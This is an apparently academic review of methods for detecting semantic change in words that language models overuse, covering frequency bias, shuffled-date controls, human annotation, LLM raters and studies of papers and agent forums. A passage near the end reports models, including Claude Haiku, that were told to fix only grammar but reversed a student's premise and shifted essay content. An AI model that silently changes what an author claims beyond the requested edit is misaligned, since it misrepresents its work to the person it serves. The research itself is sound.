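Averaged contextual vectors have higher variance for rare words. The variance of an average of n vectors is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the variance of a comparison between two periods is roughly proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. Suppose a marker word occurs 50 times before 2022 and 1,400 times after, a 28-fold rise like that of *delves* in biomedical abstracts. The sum is about 0.0207, nearly all of it from the earlier period. For a word that occurs 1,400 times in both periods, the sum is about 0.0014, so the marker word's comparison has more than 14 times the variance.

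A word's frequency also affects its vector systematically. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) put the words of Wikipedia in random order, so that no word had meaningful neighbors, and trained vectors on the result. The similarity between words still depended on how common they were, and the vectors of rare words were more spread out. A word that goes from rare to common may therefore move relative to other words even if its meaning has not changed.

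Contextual embeddings from a fixed, pretrained model have no random training variation. However, Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, reviews evidence that frequency, capitalization, punctuation and the way software splits words into pieces influence them. Punctuation is a particular concern for text written after 2022. If that text has more em dashes, as Pew Research Center's web pages do, a word's vectors could shift because of the dashes around it.

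### The shuffled-date experiment

Hamilton and colleagues had used word vectors to propose two laws of semantic change: common words change more slowly, and words with many senses change faster. Dubossarsky had helped propose a third law, that words for typical members of a category change less (a robin is a more typical bird than a parrot). In *Outta Control*, he and his colleagues tested all three laws on English fiction from 1900 to 1999, using 10 million five-word sequences from each year.

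They grouped the sequences by decade, then made a control corpus by shuffling them between decades. Each "decade" in the control was an even mixture of the whole century, so no word could have changed meaning from one to the next. A genuine law should disappear in the control, or at least be much weaker.

The laws largely persisted in the shuffled corpus. The correlation between a word's frequency and its measured change was −0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one. In a regression, frequency explained 67% of the variation in measured change in the real corpus and 56% in the shuffled one. With the number of senses added, the figures were 68% and 60%. With typicality in place of the number of senses, they were 65% and 60%. The researchers concluded that frequency probably does influence semantic change, but much less than Hamilton and colleagues had claimed.

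They also drew 30 random samples from a single year, 1999. With raw counts of neighboring words, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.915. Adjusting the counts for chance weakened it to −0.295, but compressing the adjusted counts into vectors of 300 numbers strengthened it again to −0.793, because compression distorts rare words more than common ones. Word2vec gave similar results.

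*Word Embeddings* (2020) partly supports the first law. After averaging 32 sets of vectors to reduce random variation, it found that frequency explained more of the variation in the real corpus than in a shuffled one, a difference of around 30% of the variance. Common words may therefore really change more slowly, but uncorrected distances are still not trustworthy.

These experiments concern how common a word is, but a marker word's frequency also changes between periods. Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) tested this situation in *Time-Out*. They randomly divided a corpus of American English into seven artificial periods. They gave 356 words a new meaning by gradually adding sentences in which each word replaced a different one, until the added meaning had doubled the word's frequency. They also doubled the frequency of 356 control words, but with sentences that had originally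 contained those words, so the controls gained no new meaning.

With aligned word2vec vectors, the average distance was 0.46 for the words with a new meaning and 0.37 for the controls, which had only become more common. Words whose meaning had not changed therefore showed about 80% as much distance as words whose meaning had. When the researchers classified words as changed or stable by the timing of their largest shift, aligned vectors were right for only 37% of the controls, and guessing would have been right for a third. Another method, which avoids alignment by labeling each target word with its period and training on all the text together, was right for 57%.

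With contextual embeddings, the influence of frequency depends on the measure. *Beyond frequency measures* (Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn, 2026) compared scientific terms in abstracts from 2010 and a later year, which was 2024 for astrophysics and 2020 for language processing. One measure was the best at finding terms that experts considered changed. It scales the gap between a term's averages in the two periods by how much the term's individual uses vary. Fifteen of its top 20 astrophysics terms were on the experts' list. But among the experts' terms, the measure correlated with growth in popularity at 0.65 in astrophysics and 0.69 in language processing, so it may have succeeded partly by detecting growth. Cosine distance and average pairwise distance had correlations with growth below 0.2 but were much worse at finding the experts' terms.

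### Six controls

A claim that a marker word's contexts have changed should survive all of the following controls.

| Control | Result that should stop the claim |
| --- | --- |
| Train the vectors several times on each period | Runs on the same period differ as much as runs on different periods |
| Use the same number of occurrences from each period | The shift disappears |
| Shuffle the dates and measure again, many times | At least 5% of the shuffled distances match or exceed the real one |
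| Compare two periods from before 2022 | The word moved as much between them as it did after 2022 |
| Measure control words with the same frequency and growth | At least 5% of the controls moved as much as the marker word |
| Correct for the number of words tested | The result is no longer significant |

Repeated training runs matter for static embeddings and for contextual models that researchers retrain on their own corpus. Resampling the text for each run helps capture sampling noise as well as random variation in training. *Word Embeddings* found that averaging such runs significantly improved its results on the SemEval-2020 test.

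Equal numbers of occurrences make the noise comparable between words, but they don't reduce it. Cutting the marker word's later uses from 1,400 to 50 raises the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ from about 0.021 to 0.04. This makes its distance noisier, but researchers can then compare it fairly with the distance of any other word sampled 50 times in each period. They should repeat the random selection many times and average the results. They also need a sensible minimum number of occurrences. Miletić and Falk trained static vectors for words with at least ten occurrences, but ten is too few to support a claim about any one of those words.

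Randomly shuffling the dates of texts gives a noise floor, which is the amount of change a method reports when no real change has occurred. Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, applied this test to individual words. They pooled a word's uses, reassigned the period labels at random and recalculated the distance between the periods' embeddings. They repeated this at least 1,000 times, or tried every combination if there were few enough. The p-value is the share of shuffled distances at least as large as the real one.

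On the Liverpool fan forum studied by Del Tredici and colleagues, *shovel* occurred 5 times in the earlier period and 35 times in the later one, and the distance between the two periods was 0.104. Only 2.12% of shuffled distances were at least that large, giving a p-value of 0.0212. Static embeddings must be retrained for each shuffle, which limits how many shuffles are practical. Nineteen are enough for a test at the 5% level if the real distance exceeds all nineteen shuffled distances. If a document uses the word several times, researchers should shuffle whole documents, because uses by the same writer are not independent.

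Shuffling can make the test too strict when a word has switched from one sense to another, as *A Wind of Change* (2019) points out. Both shuffled periods then contain a mixture of the two senses, so their uses are more varied than those of either real period, which can raise the noise floor. Shuffling also works better for filtering words than for ranking them. When Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn ranked terms by p-value instead of by the measure itself, the share of their top 20 astrophysics terms on the experts' list fell from 75% to 35%, probably in part because many terms tie for the smallest p-value possible with 1,000 shuffles.

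A comparison of two periods from before ChatGPT's release works like a placebo in a drug trial. The two periods should be as long and as far apart as those in the main comparison, with the same number of uses of each word. *DHPLT* (2026) provides web corpora for 2011–2015, 2020–2021 and a third period, with word counts that help with matching. In these corpora, *remote* shifted most between the first two periods, as people began to use it for working from home. A placebo comparison that spans the start of the pandemic could therefore set the threshold for a real shift too high for some words, so it is better to have a second one that ends in 2019.

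Control words are the most important check for marker words, and the hardest to find. Few words become 28 times as common while keeping the same meaning, and those that do often belong to a new topic. Researchers can instead make artificial controls. They take a word that was common in both periods and that language models do not overuse, then randomly remove most of its earlier occurrences until its counts match those of the marker word. A word with 1,400 uses in each period would keep 50 from the earlier one. *Communicative need modulates competition in language change* (2020) describes simulations that use the same principle. If the method detects a change of meaning when only the word's frequency has changed, it is biased. About 100 such controls would show how much change the method measures when a word becomes this much more common but keeps its meaning.

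A search of many words needs a correction for multiple tests, because some unchanged words will pass by chance. The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and aims to limit the share of false results among the words reported. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

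P₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

and accepts the first k words. *Shovel* was one of 97 words, and this correction raised its p-value to 0.0605, above the threshold. But *shovel* really had gained a metaphorical use on the forum, and five early examples were too few to confirm it. A failed test should stop a claim of change, but it doesn't show that a word's meaning is stable.

Liu, Medlar and Głowacka also planted 500 artificial shifts in a vocabulary of about 31,000 words. After correction, the test flagged between 177 and 189 words, almost all of them correctly, but missed more than 60% of the planted shifts. Some of these shifts involved as little as one altered sentence.

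Even a corrected result can be misleading. On the fan forum, 30 words were significant after correction, but forum members considered five of them unchanged. That is one in six of the significant words, well above the intended 5%. The numbers are small, but a more basic problem is that the test detects any difference in context, including one caused by a new topic, a news event or a composition effect. People therefore have to read the examples to check whether a word's meaning has changed.

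### Confirmation by human readers

The usual method doesn't require a list of senses in advance. In SemEval-2020, which used this method, readers rated how closely related two uses of a word were, from 1 to 4. The organizers mixed the uses from both periods and showed readers the pairs in random order, without dates (Schlechtweg, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2021, *DWUG*).

Hiding the dates of the examples keeps readers' expectations of a change from influencing their judgments. Dates are harder to hide in text from after 2022, because a sentence that mentions ChatGPT or contains several marker words reveals its approximate date. Researchers can show only a short stretch of text around the word and leave out examples with obvious clues to the date.

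With 100 uses from each period, there are 19,900 possible pairs, so readers rate only a selection. In the first round, the organizers linked a tenth of the uses to form initial groups. In later rounds, readers compared each remaining use with one example from each group. If two ratings of a pair differed by two points or more, another reader rated it.

A program then treats the uses as points in a graph and the ratings as links between them. It takes the median rating for each pair and subtracts 2.5, so that ratings of 3 (closely related) and 4 (identical) become positive links, while ratings of 1 (unrelated) and 2 (distantly related) become negative ones. It looks for the grouping that minimizes L:

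L = (sum of positive links between groups) + (sum of negative links within groups, ignoring the minus sign)

Each group represents one sense of the word. A few mistaken ratings have little effect on the groups because the program uses all the links together. Researchers can then restore the dates and compare how common each sense was in the two periods.

*The DURel Annotation Tool* (Schlechtweg, Virk and colleagues, 2023) includes an example graph of six uses of *arm*, three from 1824–1860 and three from 1953–1985. The graph has three groups: a body part, a weapon and an arm of the sea. The weapon sense appears only in the earlier period and the sea sense only in the later one. English still has the weapon sense, but the sample was too small to include it in both periods.

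Readers often disagree. Phan-Tat and colleagues cite overall agreement of about 0.52 for English, 0.60 for German and 0.58 for Swedish in SemEval-2020, where 1 is perfect agreement. Asking experts directly whether a term has changed seems to work worse. In the study by Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn, average agreement between experts was 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For terms that an expert marked as changed in meaning, the agreement rate was only 19%.

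Researchers should choose a minimum level of agreement among readers before they see the results. If readers cannot agree on which uses of *utilize* mean "use to the fullest potential", researchers cannot use the data to show that this sense has declined. They should then either write clearer definitions and draw a new sample, or drop the claim.

### How many uses to read

The number of uses needed depends on the size of the change. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of a sense in the two periods. The number of uses per period is approximately:

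n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a change of a given size, z₂ is 0.84. Researchers then need about 385 uses of a word per period to detect a sense growing from 40% to 50% of those uses. If they test 100 words with a Bonferroni correction, z₁ rises to 3.48 and they need about 915 uses of each word per period.

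With 100 uses per period, as in SemEval, a test would detect this ten-point change only about 30% of the time. For 80% power, the sense would have to grow from 40% to about 60% of uses. Miletić and Falk's groups of examples suggested that the fuller sense of *utilize* fell from roughly 45% to 30% of uses, and confirming a drop of that size would take about 160 uses per period.

Readers' errors in assigning senses increase the number of uses needed. If they assign 10% of the uses of each sense to the other, a rise from 40% to 50% looks like a rise from 42% to 50%, and the number needed grows from 385 to about 605. The formula also assumes that uses are independent, so researchers should take at most one per document. Small, clean sources such as exam scripts may not contain 385 uses of a rarer word.

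Rating every pair is impractical for 770 uses, which form almost 300,000 pairs. For Latin, the SemEval organizers instead had readers compare each use with written definitions of the senses. With three definitions, 770 uses need 2,310 judgments. A sensible compromise is to rate pairs from a small sample to establish the senses, write definitions for them, and then have readers apply the definitions to a larger, separate sample.

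### Language models as raters

Language models could do this work much faster, and tests of their accuracy are encouraging but mixed. According to *(Chat)GPT v BERT* (2024), GPT-3.5 was nearly as good as BERT at recognizing long-term changes in meaning but significantly worse at recognizing short-term ones. *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* found that GPT-4 performed about as well as XL-LEXEME in English, the only language it tested GPT-4 on.

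Accurate ratings of individual uses do not guarantee accurate conclusions about change. *The BD-LSC Dataset* tested GPT-4o on ten slang words. When the prompt included a few examples, the model scored about 90% at matching words to their senses in one period, but 77% at labeling the changes between that period and the next. It also scored 77% at labeling changes without examples, and it scored zero on *salty* both times. These scores are very imprecise because each of the ten words accounts for ten percentage points.

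Models can also blur the boundaries between senses. *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated highly with people's, but were too low for pairs with the same sense and too high for pairs with different senses. Grouping uses into senses depends on this distinction. When Schlechtweg, Virk and colleagues used XL-LEXEME to group 50 uses of each of 18 Swedish words, the average match with a lexicographer's groups was 0.343, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random grouping would give. Eight of the words scored zero or below. On the six uses of *arm*, the model grouped the body part with the weapon.

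Current models are probably more accurate than the ones in these tests, but even a model that scores well on old benchmarks may share the usage under study. If language models use *utilize* as a synonym for *use*, a model may rate the word as having the same meaning in "utilize its full potential" and "utilize a standard test", and so miss the loosening that people would notice.

A model can also create a false change if it makes different errors on text from different periods. Suppose the looser sense of *utilize* accounts for 40% of uses both before and after 2022. A model labels all of these correctly, but it mislabels 5% of the stricter uses as looser in the old text and 20% in the new text, where the style is more like its own. The measured share of looser uses would rise from 43% to 52% even though usage had not changed, and rerunning the model would not expose the error.

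Asking several models may not help either, because they may share the same bias. In the study by Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn, three models from different companies classified 390 language-processing terms. The models agreed with one another (average Cohen's kappa of 0.48) more than with the expert (0.38 to 0.41). In astrophysics, however, they agreed with one another no more than with the expert.

Using an older model is a partial safeguard. BERT and the model underlying XL-LEXEME both predate ChatGPT, so their original training could not have included later usage. However, they may misinterpret senses that emerged after that training.

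The essential check is to have people label a random sample from each period, without seeing the dates or the model's answers, and to calculate the model's error rate separately for each period. If the error rates differ, researchers should correct the estimates or rely on the human labels. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure for deciding when a model can justifiably replace human annotators. A simple, similar check is to leave out each person in turn and test whether the model agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person did. The model should pass in both periods and on the marker words themselves, because accuracy on *plane* or *arm* is weak evidence of accuracy on *utilize*.

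## What studies of meaning have found so far

Miletić and Falk provide the most direct evidence about word meaning in text written since ChatGPT's release. Other studies report different kinds of semantic change, such as changes in AI agents' posts or in what a whole essay argues.

### Frequency and density in research papers

Miletić and Falk collected 37,760 papers on language technology, in which 71,993 content words occur both before and after ChatGPT's release. Of these words, 9,353 (13%) changed significantly in frequency, and slightly more than half of those became more common. If every use of a word were independent, only about seven words would pass the significance threshold by chance.

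To look for changes in meaning, researchers trained word2vec on text from each period and calculated every word's neighborhood density from its 100 nearest neighbors. Among words whose frequency had changed, growth in frequency correlated at −0.26 with change in density, so words that became more common tended to fall in density, which suggests that their contexts became more varied.

With more than 9,000 words, a correlation of −0.26 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ranks. The words also include technical terms such as *prompt*, whose contexts changed because the field did. Miletić and Falk list 26 words that rose sharply both in the papers and in passages edited by GPT-3.5, and these are a better guide to the influence of language models. Density fell for 16 and rose for 10. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third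 of the time if both directions were equally likely, so this result gives no sign that marker words in general are becoming looser.

The figures for single words are also hard to interpret. The density of *utilize* fell by 0.026, which fits the claim that it has broadened toward "use". But the density of the verb *use* fell by 0.064 while the verb became rarer, and it is hard to see how such a general verb could have broadened more than *utilize* did. The density of *ensure* rose by 0.013, supposedly because it narrowed toward "guarantee", but the density of *same* rose just as much, and its meaning does not seem to have narrowed.

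All four changes are statistically significant. However, the test compares a word's 100 similarity scores from one period with its 100 from the other, so it doesn't show whether the change is larger than usual. Miletić and Falk would have needed to compare two earlier periods to show that, and they did not. They also did not control for frequency when they compared densities, so frequency bias may explain part of the −0.26. The bias is probably not overwhelming, because *underscore* became 21 times as common and its density hardly changed.

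Conference paperwork can affect these measures. The adjective *blank* became five times as common, and its density fell by 0.051, the largest drop of any adjective on the list. This is probably because conferences now print a checklist on responsible research with many papers, and authors leave some of the answers blank. Miletić and Falk suggest that this checklist is also the source of several fast-growing phrases, such as "name or uniquely identify individual people".

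### Four words in detail

The analysis of individual sentences is better controlled because it uses the same number of examples from each period. For each word, Miletić and Falk took up to 1,000 sentences per period, obtained a contextual vector for each use and sorted the vectors into eight clusters. They describe two of the eight clusters for each of *ensure*, *utilize*, *crucial* and *notably*. All four words are common enough to reach the 1,000-sentence limit in both periods.

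The table gives their figures as shares of the 1,000 uses from each period. The last column shows how many standard errors each cluster's mix of early and late uses is from an even split.

| Word and use | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Distance from an even split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ensure*, broad sense similar to "in order to" | 28% | 15% | 6.2 |
| *ensure*, "guarantee" | 16% | 21% | 2.7 |
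| *utilize*, "use to the fullest potential" | 17% | 11% | 3.4 |
| *utilize*, "make use of" | 16% | 20% | 2.3 |
| *crucial*, "decisive for an outcome" | 8% | 6% | 1.9 |
| *crucial*, "important" | 8% | 13% | 3.5 |
| *notably*, "especially" | 11% | 6% | 3.4 |
| *notably*, "very" | 14% | 17% | 2.1 |

With eight clusters per word, a cluster needs to be about 2.7 standard errors from an even split to be significant after a Bonferroni correction. Of the two clusters that would show the new meanings spreading, the "guarantee" cluster is borderline and the "make use of" cluster does not reach the threshold. The evidence that the older uses of *ensure* and *utilize* declined is much stronger. Each of the four words has one cluster that would remain significant after a correction for all 32 clusters, so the contexts of these words in the papers did shift.

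The older uses became more common even though their share of the total fell. *Utilize* occurred 222 times per million words before ChatGPT and 454 times after. If the samples are representative, the "fullest potential" cluster grew from about 37 uses per million words to 51, while the "make use of" cluster grew from about 35 to 90. For the other three words, the older use also became more common, but the newer use grew faster. One would expect this if models were adding uses of one kind to papers whose authors otherwise wrote as before.

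It is less clear that the clusters correspond to senses. Miletić and Falk chose four representative sentences from each cluster by hand, and they do not report having readers label the uses without seeing the dates. The sentences they print differ in grammar as consistently as in meaning. All four examples of the fuller sense of *utilize* contain "to utilize", and all four of the looser sense contain "we utilize". In the broad examples of *ensure*, the verb is followed by a "that" clause, while in the "guarantee" examples it is followed by a noun phrase. Yet "guarantee" would fit just as well in one of the broad examples, "to ensure that the questions assess the same content".

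The examples of *crucial* follow a similar pattern. In the older cluster, the word comes before a noun, as in "crucial factors", and in the newer one it appears in phrases like "it is crucial to understand". *Notably* is the best case for two distinct senses, because "especially" and "very" are not interchangeable, but the growth of the "very" sense is only 2.1 standard errors from an even split.

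These results may still matter, because a change in grammatical pattern can be an early stage of semantic change. But they do not show that *utilize* in "we utilize a classifier" means something different now than it did in 2021. Researchers could test this by comparing the meaning of *utilize* over time within the "we utilize" pattern alone.

The clusters also cover only part of each word's use. The two for *utilize* contain 32% of the sampled sentences, and the two for *ensure* contain 40%. Either sense could also occur in the other six clusters, so the percentages in the table may not be the full share of each sense.

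Differences in topic could also explain the results. Miletić and Falk sorted the papers into 70 topics and found 31 unbalanced, meaning that more than 60% of a topic's papers came from one period after adjusting for the number of papers in each period. In the newer clusters of *ensure* and *utilize*, 57% and 56% of uses are recent, a skew no larger than that of many topics they counted as broadly balanced. If a cluster mostly reflected one topic, a skew of that size could occur without any change in how people use the word.

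### The missing measurement in edited passages

Model editing could plausibly have caused the shift in *utilize*, and Miletić and Falk have data that could test this. When GPT-3.5 improved their 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, *utilize* rose from 257 to 1,906 occurrences per million words, while *use* fell from 4,396 to 2,934. The model evidently replaced *use* with *utilize* in many places.

But they did not measure word meaning in these passages. The edits show that a model adds *utilize*, and the papers show that the word's contexts shifted, but nothing yet shows that the model adds the kinds of uses that became more common. Judging by the frequencies in the study, the edited passages should contain roughly 900 uses of *utilize* and the originals about 125. That is enough to estimate how GPT-3.5 uses the word, and the passages are public. If most of the added uses were "we utilize" where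 the original had "we use", editing would be enough to explain the shift.

GPT-3.5 may not account for the rise of every marker word. *Underscore* had the largest relative increase of any style word on the verb list, but it is not among the 100 verbs whose frequency the editing raised most. Other models, or other ways of using them, may explain its rise.

### Synonyms that rose together

Galpin and colleagues describe the changes in biomedical abstracts as primarily "semantic and pragmatic" rather than purely lexical, but they did not measure contexts or senses. For each of 32 marker words, they took synonyms from Merriam-Webster's thesaurus and had GPT-4o mini pick the five most relevant to academic abstracts. They then compared word frequencies in 2020 and 2024.

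They argue that marker words add emphasis and do not simply replace their synonyms, because most of the synonyms also became more common. Use of *underscore* grew by 766%, *emphasize* by 181% and *highlight* by 79%, while *stress* fell by only 3%.

Added emphasis could explain these frequencies, but so could other changes. Models also overuse *emphasize* and *highlight*, so *underscore* may have replaced other words even though these synonyms became more common too. For example, a model might change "our results show" to "our findings underscore", and the comparison would miss this because *show* is not on the list of synonyms for *underscore*. Using a language model to choose the synonyms may have made this problem worse, since it could favor words that models overuse.

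Comparing percentages can also hide the replacement of one word by another. *Meticulously* rose by 992%, but it started at 0.5 uses per million words and so gained only about five. *Carefully* fell by 9.8%. If it occurred 50 times per million words in 2020, it lost about five uses per million, enough to account for the entire rise of *meticulously*. The adjective *important*, which the thesaurus lists as a synonym of *significant*, *crucial* and *noteworthy*, fell by 23%. A drop that large in a common word could offset large percentage increases in several rare ones.

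Galpin and colleagues also looked for words that models might be displacing. They found 72 with an unexplained decline in abstracts, but only 13 of these were also less common in abstracts written by ChatGPT. Most of the 13 had fluctuated for years, and none of the declines mirrored the abrupt rises in the use of other words. This makes it less likely that models simply swap one word for another, but a model that rewrites whole sentences could cause small declines in many common words.

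The clusters for *crucial* in the language-technology papers offer some support for the idea of added emphasis. If the samples are representative, the cluster with phrases like "it is crucial to" grew from about 6 to 19 uses per million words. Such a phrase can turn a plain statement of what researchers did into a claim about its importance. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to compare edited passages with their originals and count how often the edit adds a judgment the author had not made. These additions would change what the sentences assert, whether or not *crucial* itself had weakened.

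### Word use among AI agents

In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied the first eight weeks of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to post and reply. The forum had more than 170,000 registered agents. The agents coined their own words, and more than 521 agents used *crustafarian*, meaning a follower of a religion that agents had founded on the site.

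The study used a shared reference model to compare each word's vectors from one week to the next. The average cosine distance was 0.226 on Moltbook and 0.120 on Reddit. It was 0.111 on PTT, a Taiwanese forum, where the researchers compared months instead of weeks. They concluded that word meanings drifted about twice as fast among the agents on Moltbook.

Lin and colleagues' own checks suggest a smaller difference. When they used XL-LEXEME, the contextual model, to measure the 500 words that had drifted most on each platform, Moltbook scored 0.093, only 15% higher than Reddit's 0.081. Shuffling the order of the periods gave a noise floor of 0.101 for Moltbook and 0.017 for PTT. With these subtracted, the agents' drift on Moltbook is about 1.3 times that of PTT, rather than twice.

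A forum's age may also affect its average distance. A young Reddit forum about programming with AI had an average distance of 0.461 in its first eight weeks, twice Moltbook's. Lin and colleagues discount this figure because the forum was tiny at first and grew quickly. That is reasonable, but Moltbook was also new, so comparing it with established human forums cannot separate the effect of its age from that of its members.

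The second main finding is that the sizes of successive weekly shifts were more strongly correlated than one would expect from weeks in random order on PTT and Reddit, but not on Moltbook. The correlations averaged 0.622 on PTT, 0.313 on Reddit and 0.167 on Moltbook. The researchers argue that past usage in human communities constrains how far a word can move next, so the size of one week's shift should help predict the size of the next.

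This result is uncertain because a correlation from seven pairs of values is very imprecise. When Lin and colleagues cut the longer series from the human forums into eight-period stretches, the average fell to 0.039 for PTT and 0.021 for Reddit. Both averages are lower than Moltbook's figure, as is the young programming forum's score of 0.082. They stress that the programming forum's score was statistically significant and Moltbook's was not, but this does not show that the two differ in the direction they propose.

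Even if both findings held up, they would describe only how agents on Moltbook use words among themselves. The study includes no people who read the agents' posts and then wrote something. It is relevant to human writing mainly as a warning about mixed corpora. If text by agents has a higher noise floor than text by people, a corpus that contains more agent text after 2022 will show more apparent change, even if human usage stayed the same.

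*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) also studied Moltbook, but at the level of posts. Each snapshot contained up to 750 posts, represented by their titles and first 300 characters. The content of successive snapshots became less similar over several hours, and there was no strong weekly cycle. An average of whole posts mostly reflects what the agents were discussing, so it can change a lot even if no word changes its meaning. Several initially promising patterns disappeared when Kopteva applied controls.

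### Changes in the meaning of a whole text

In one essay from the experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a student argued that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". The edit reverses the student's premise, but a study of word senses would not detect this because *drawbacks*, *benefits* and *outweigh* keep their usual meanings.

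The researchers compared the students' own revisions of 86 such essays with revisions by models from three companies, representing each essay as a single vector. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions, even purely grammatical ones, moved them further and in a common direction.

The models also received an expert's comments on each draft, some of which concerned its content, so asking for grammar edits alone was somewhat contradictory. The comments cannot fully explain the changes, because the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more without them. A vector for a whole essay reflects style as well as content, so the distance it moved does not measure change in meaning alone. The reversed premise is better evidence that an edit can alter an argument, but a few examples are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

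*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also reports a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to a language model. Among the 27 who relied on it heavily, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without access. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, so the model may not have caused their neutrality.

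*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that models keep the content of a text but make its style more uniform. The final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human texts, including Reddit stories, research abstracts and political speeches. In 87% of cases, the vectors of the original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

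Style changed much more. Across 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, rewriting generally reduced the variance of a score for writing complexity, with significant reductions of about 21–50%. However, the variance rose for abstracts when Llama 3 corrected their syntax and grammar. Rewrites of a story about someone tied to a chair show how style can vary while the events stay the same. GPT-3.5 wrote "I could still twist my torso a little" when asked for natural prose and "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained" when asked for academic prose.

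The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Sourati and colleagues report no similarity scores for different texts on the same subject, so it is hard to know how strict a threshold of 0.95 is. It corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between the vectors, so every text could still have moved slightly in the same direction. Reversing a single premise might also have little effect on the vector of a long essay. High similarity is therefore good evidence that the rewrites kept their subject and most of their content, but weak evidence that they kept every claim.

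The tasks also differed. Sourati and colleagues mostly asked for light rewriting, often of stories and abstracts, while the essay study used argumentative texts and some of its instructions invited new content. An argument is easier to distort than a story because its conclusion may depend on a single "not" or "perhaps". The essay study also used newer models, and GPT-5 mini changed the essays the most.

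Miletić and Falk asked 20 researchers to compare 200 of their original passages with versions edited by GPT-3.5. The readers tended to find the edited versions clearer and more exciting, but Miletić and Falk did not ask them whether both versions made the same claims. In the pair printed as an example, translation systems "can naturally include numerous languages" in one passage, evidently the original because it has grammatical slips, and "now embrace multiple languages" in the other. The edit changed a claim about what the systems are able to do into a claim about what they now do.

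Rewriting can also make a word a weaker clue to its writer's personality or values without changing the word's definition. Sourati and colleagues used texts by people who had completed psychological questionnaires and tested whether known links between vocabulary and personality remained after rewriting. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a Nature Asia press release about the study, rewriting weakened the link between words about friends and how much people value loyalty, but the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism remained.

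These measurements of whole texts don't show whether a word has changed its sense. But an edit that preserves a text's content can contribute to a shift in a word's meaning across a corpus. In the translation example, the original describes a method "employing shared attention", and the edited version has "utilizes shared attention". The claim is the same, so *utilize* here means what *employ* meant in the original.

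## Ruling out other causes of a change after 2022

The contexts of *ensure*, *utilize*, *crucial* and *notably* shifted in language-technology papers after 2022, but research topics, author populations and publishing formats also changed. Each of these possible causes would produce a different pattern, so researchers can test for most of them with existing data. So far they have applied these tests mainly to word frequencies, but the same tests would work for the share of a word's uses in each sense.

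### Rival causes and how to test them

If a change merely continues a trend that began before ChatGPT, its curve should not bend in late 2022. In computer science, for example, Bekkerman and colleagues found that papers had been growing more alike in topic since 2015, at an almost constant rate. Researchers can check for this by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing it with what happened, then repeating the test with a false date. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, did this with 398,296 abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. Lee used half of the journals to pick 47 style words whose use had surged, then counted those words in the other half. About 60% of abstracts from 2026 contained at least one of them, compared with 27% projected from earlier years. When Lee ran the same procedure on target years before ChatGPT, the gap between the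 actual and projected shares never exceeded 2.9 percentage points.

Ordinary drift also gives no particular reason to expect rising and falling words to appear together less often. In 2019, Korean abstracts that contained one of five rising words were as likely as others to contain *salpyeoboda* ("examine"), a plain verb that later declined. In 2026, 7.3% of abstracts with one of the rising words contained it, compared with 12.7% of other abstracts. This suggests that whole abstracts had been rewritten in a new style, though Lee notes that authors who had adopted the style themselves would produce the same pattern.

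New topics should mostly affect content words, and mostly in the fields where the topics arose. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. A program picked the words that had grown most since 2022, and its lists included *configuration*, *children*, *marriage* and *oxygen* because people were asking about different things. Researchers can test for this effect by comparing texts on the same topic. Lee paired each abstract from 2026 with the most similar earlier abstract in the same journal, and the gap remained at 34 points. It fell to 14.7 points when Lee kept only the words that three language models all classified as style. But a shorter list matches fewer abstracts whatever the cause, so the drop is not necessarily due to topics.

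If the end of Covid research explains the change, words that surged in 2020 and 2021 should fall back afterwards, mainly in medicine. The pandemic can also cause a break that looks like an effect of ChatGPT. Bekkerman and colleagues found that biomedical publishing, especially in Asia, slowed in 2022 and rebounded in 2023, probably because of the pandemic. Researchers can check for such effects by looking at fields with little Covid research, such as mathematics, or by testing a false date during the pandemic. When Lee used 2021 as the target year, the method picked up the Korean phrase for keeping one's distance, but the largest gap for a set of words was only 1.8 points.

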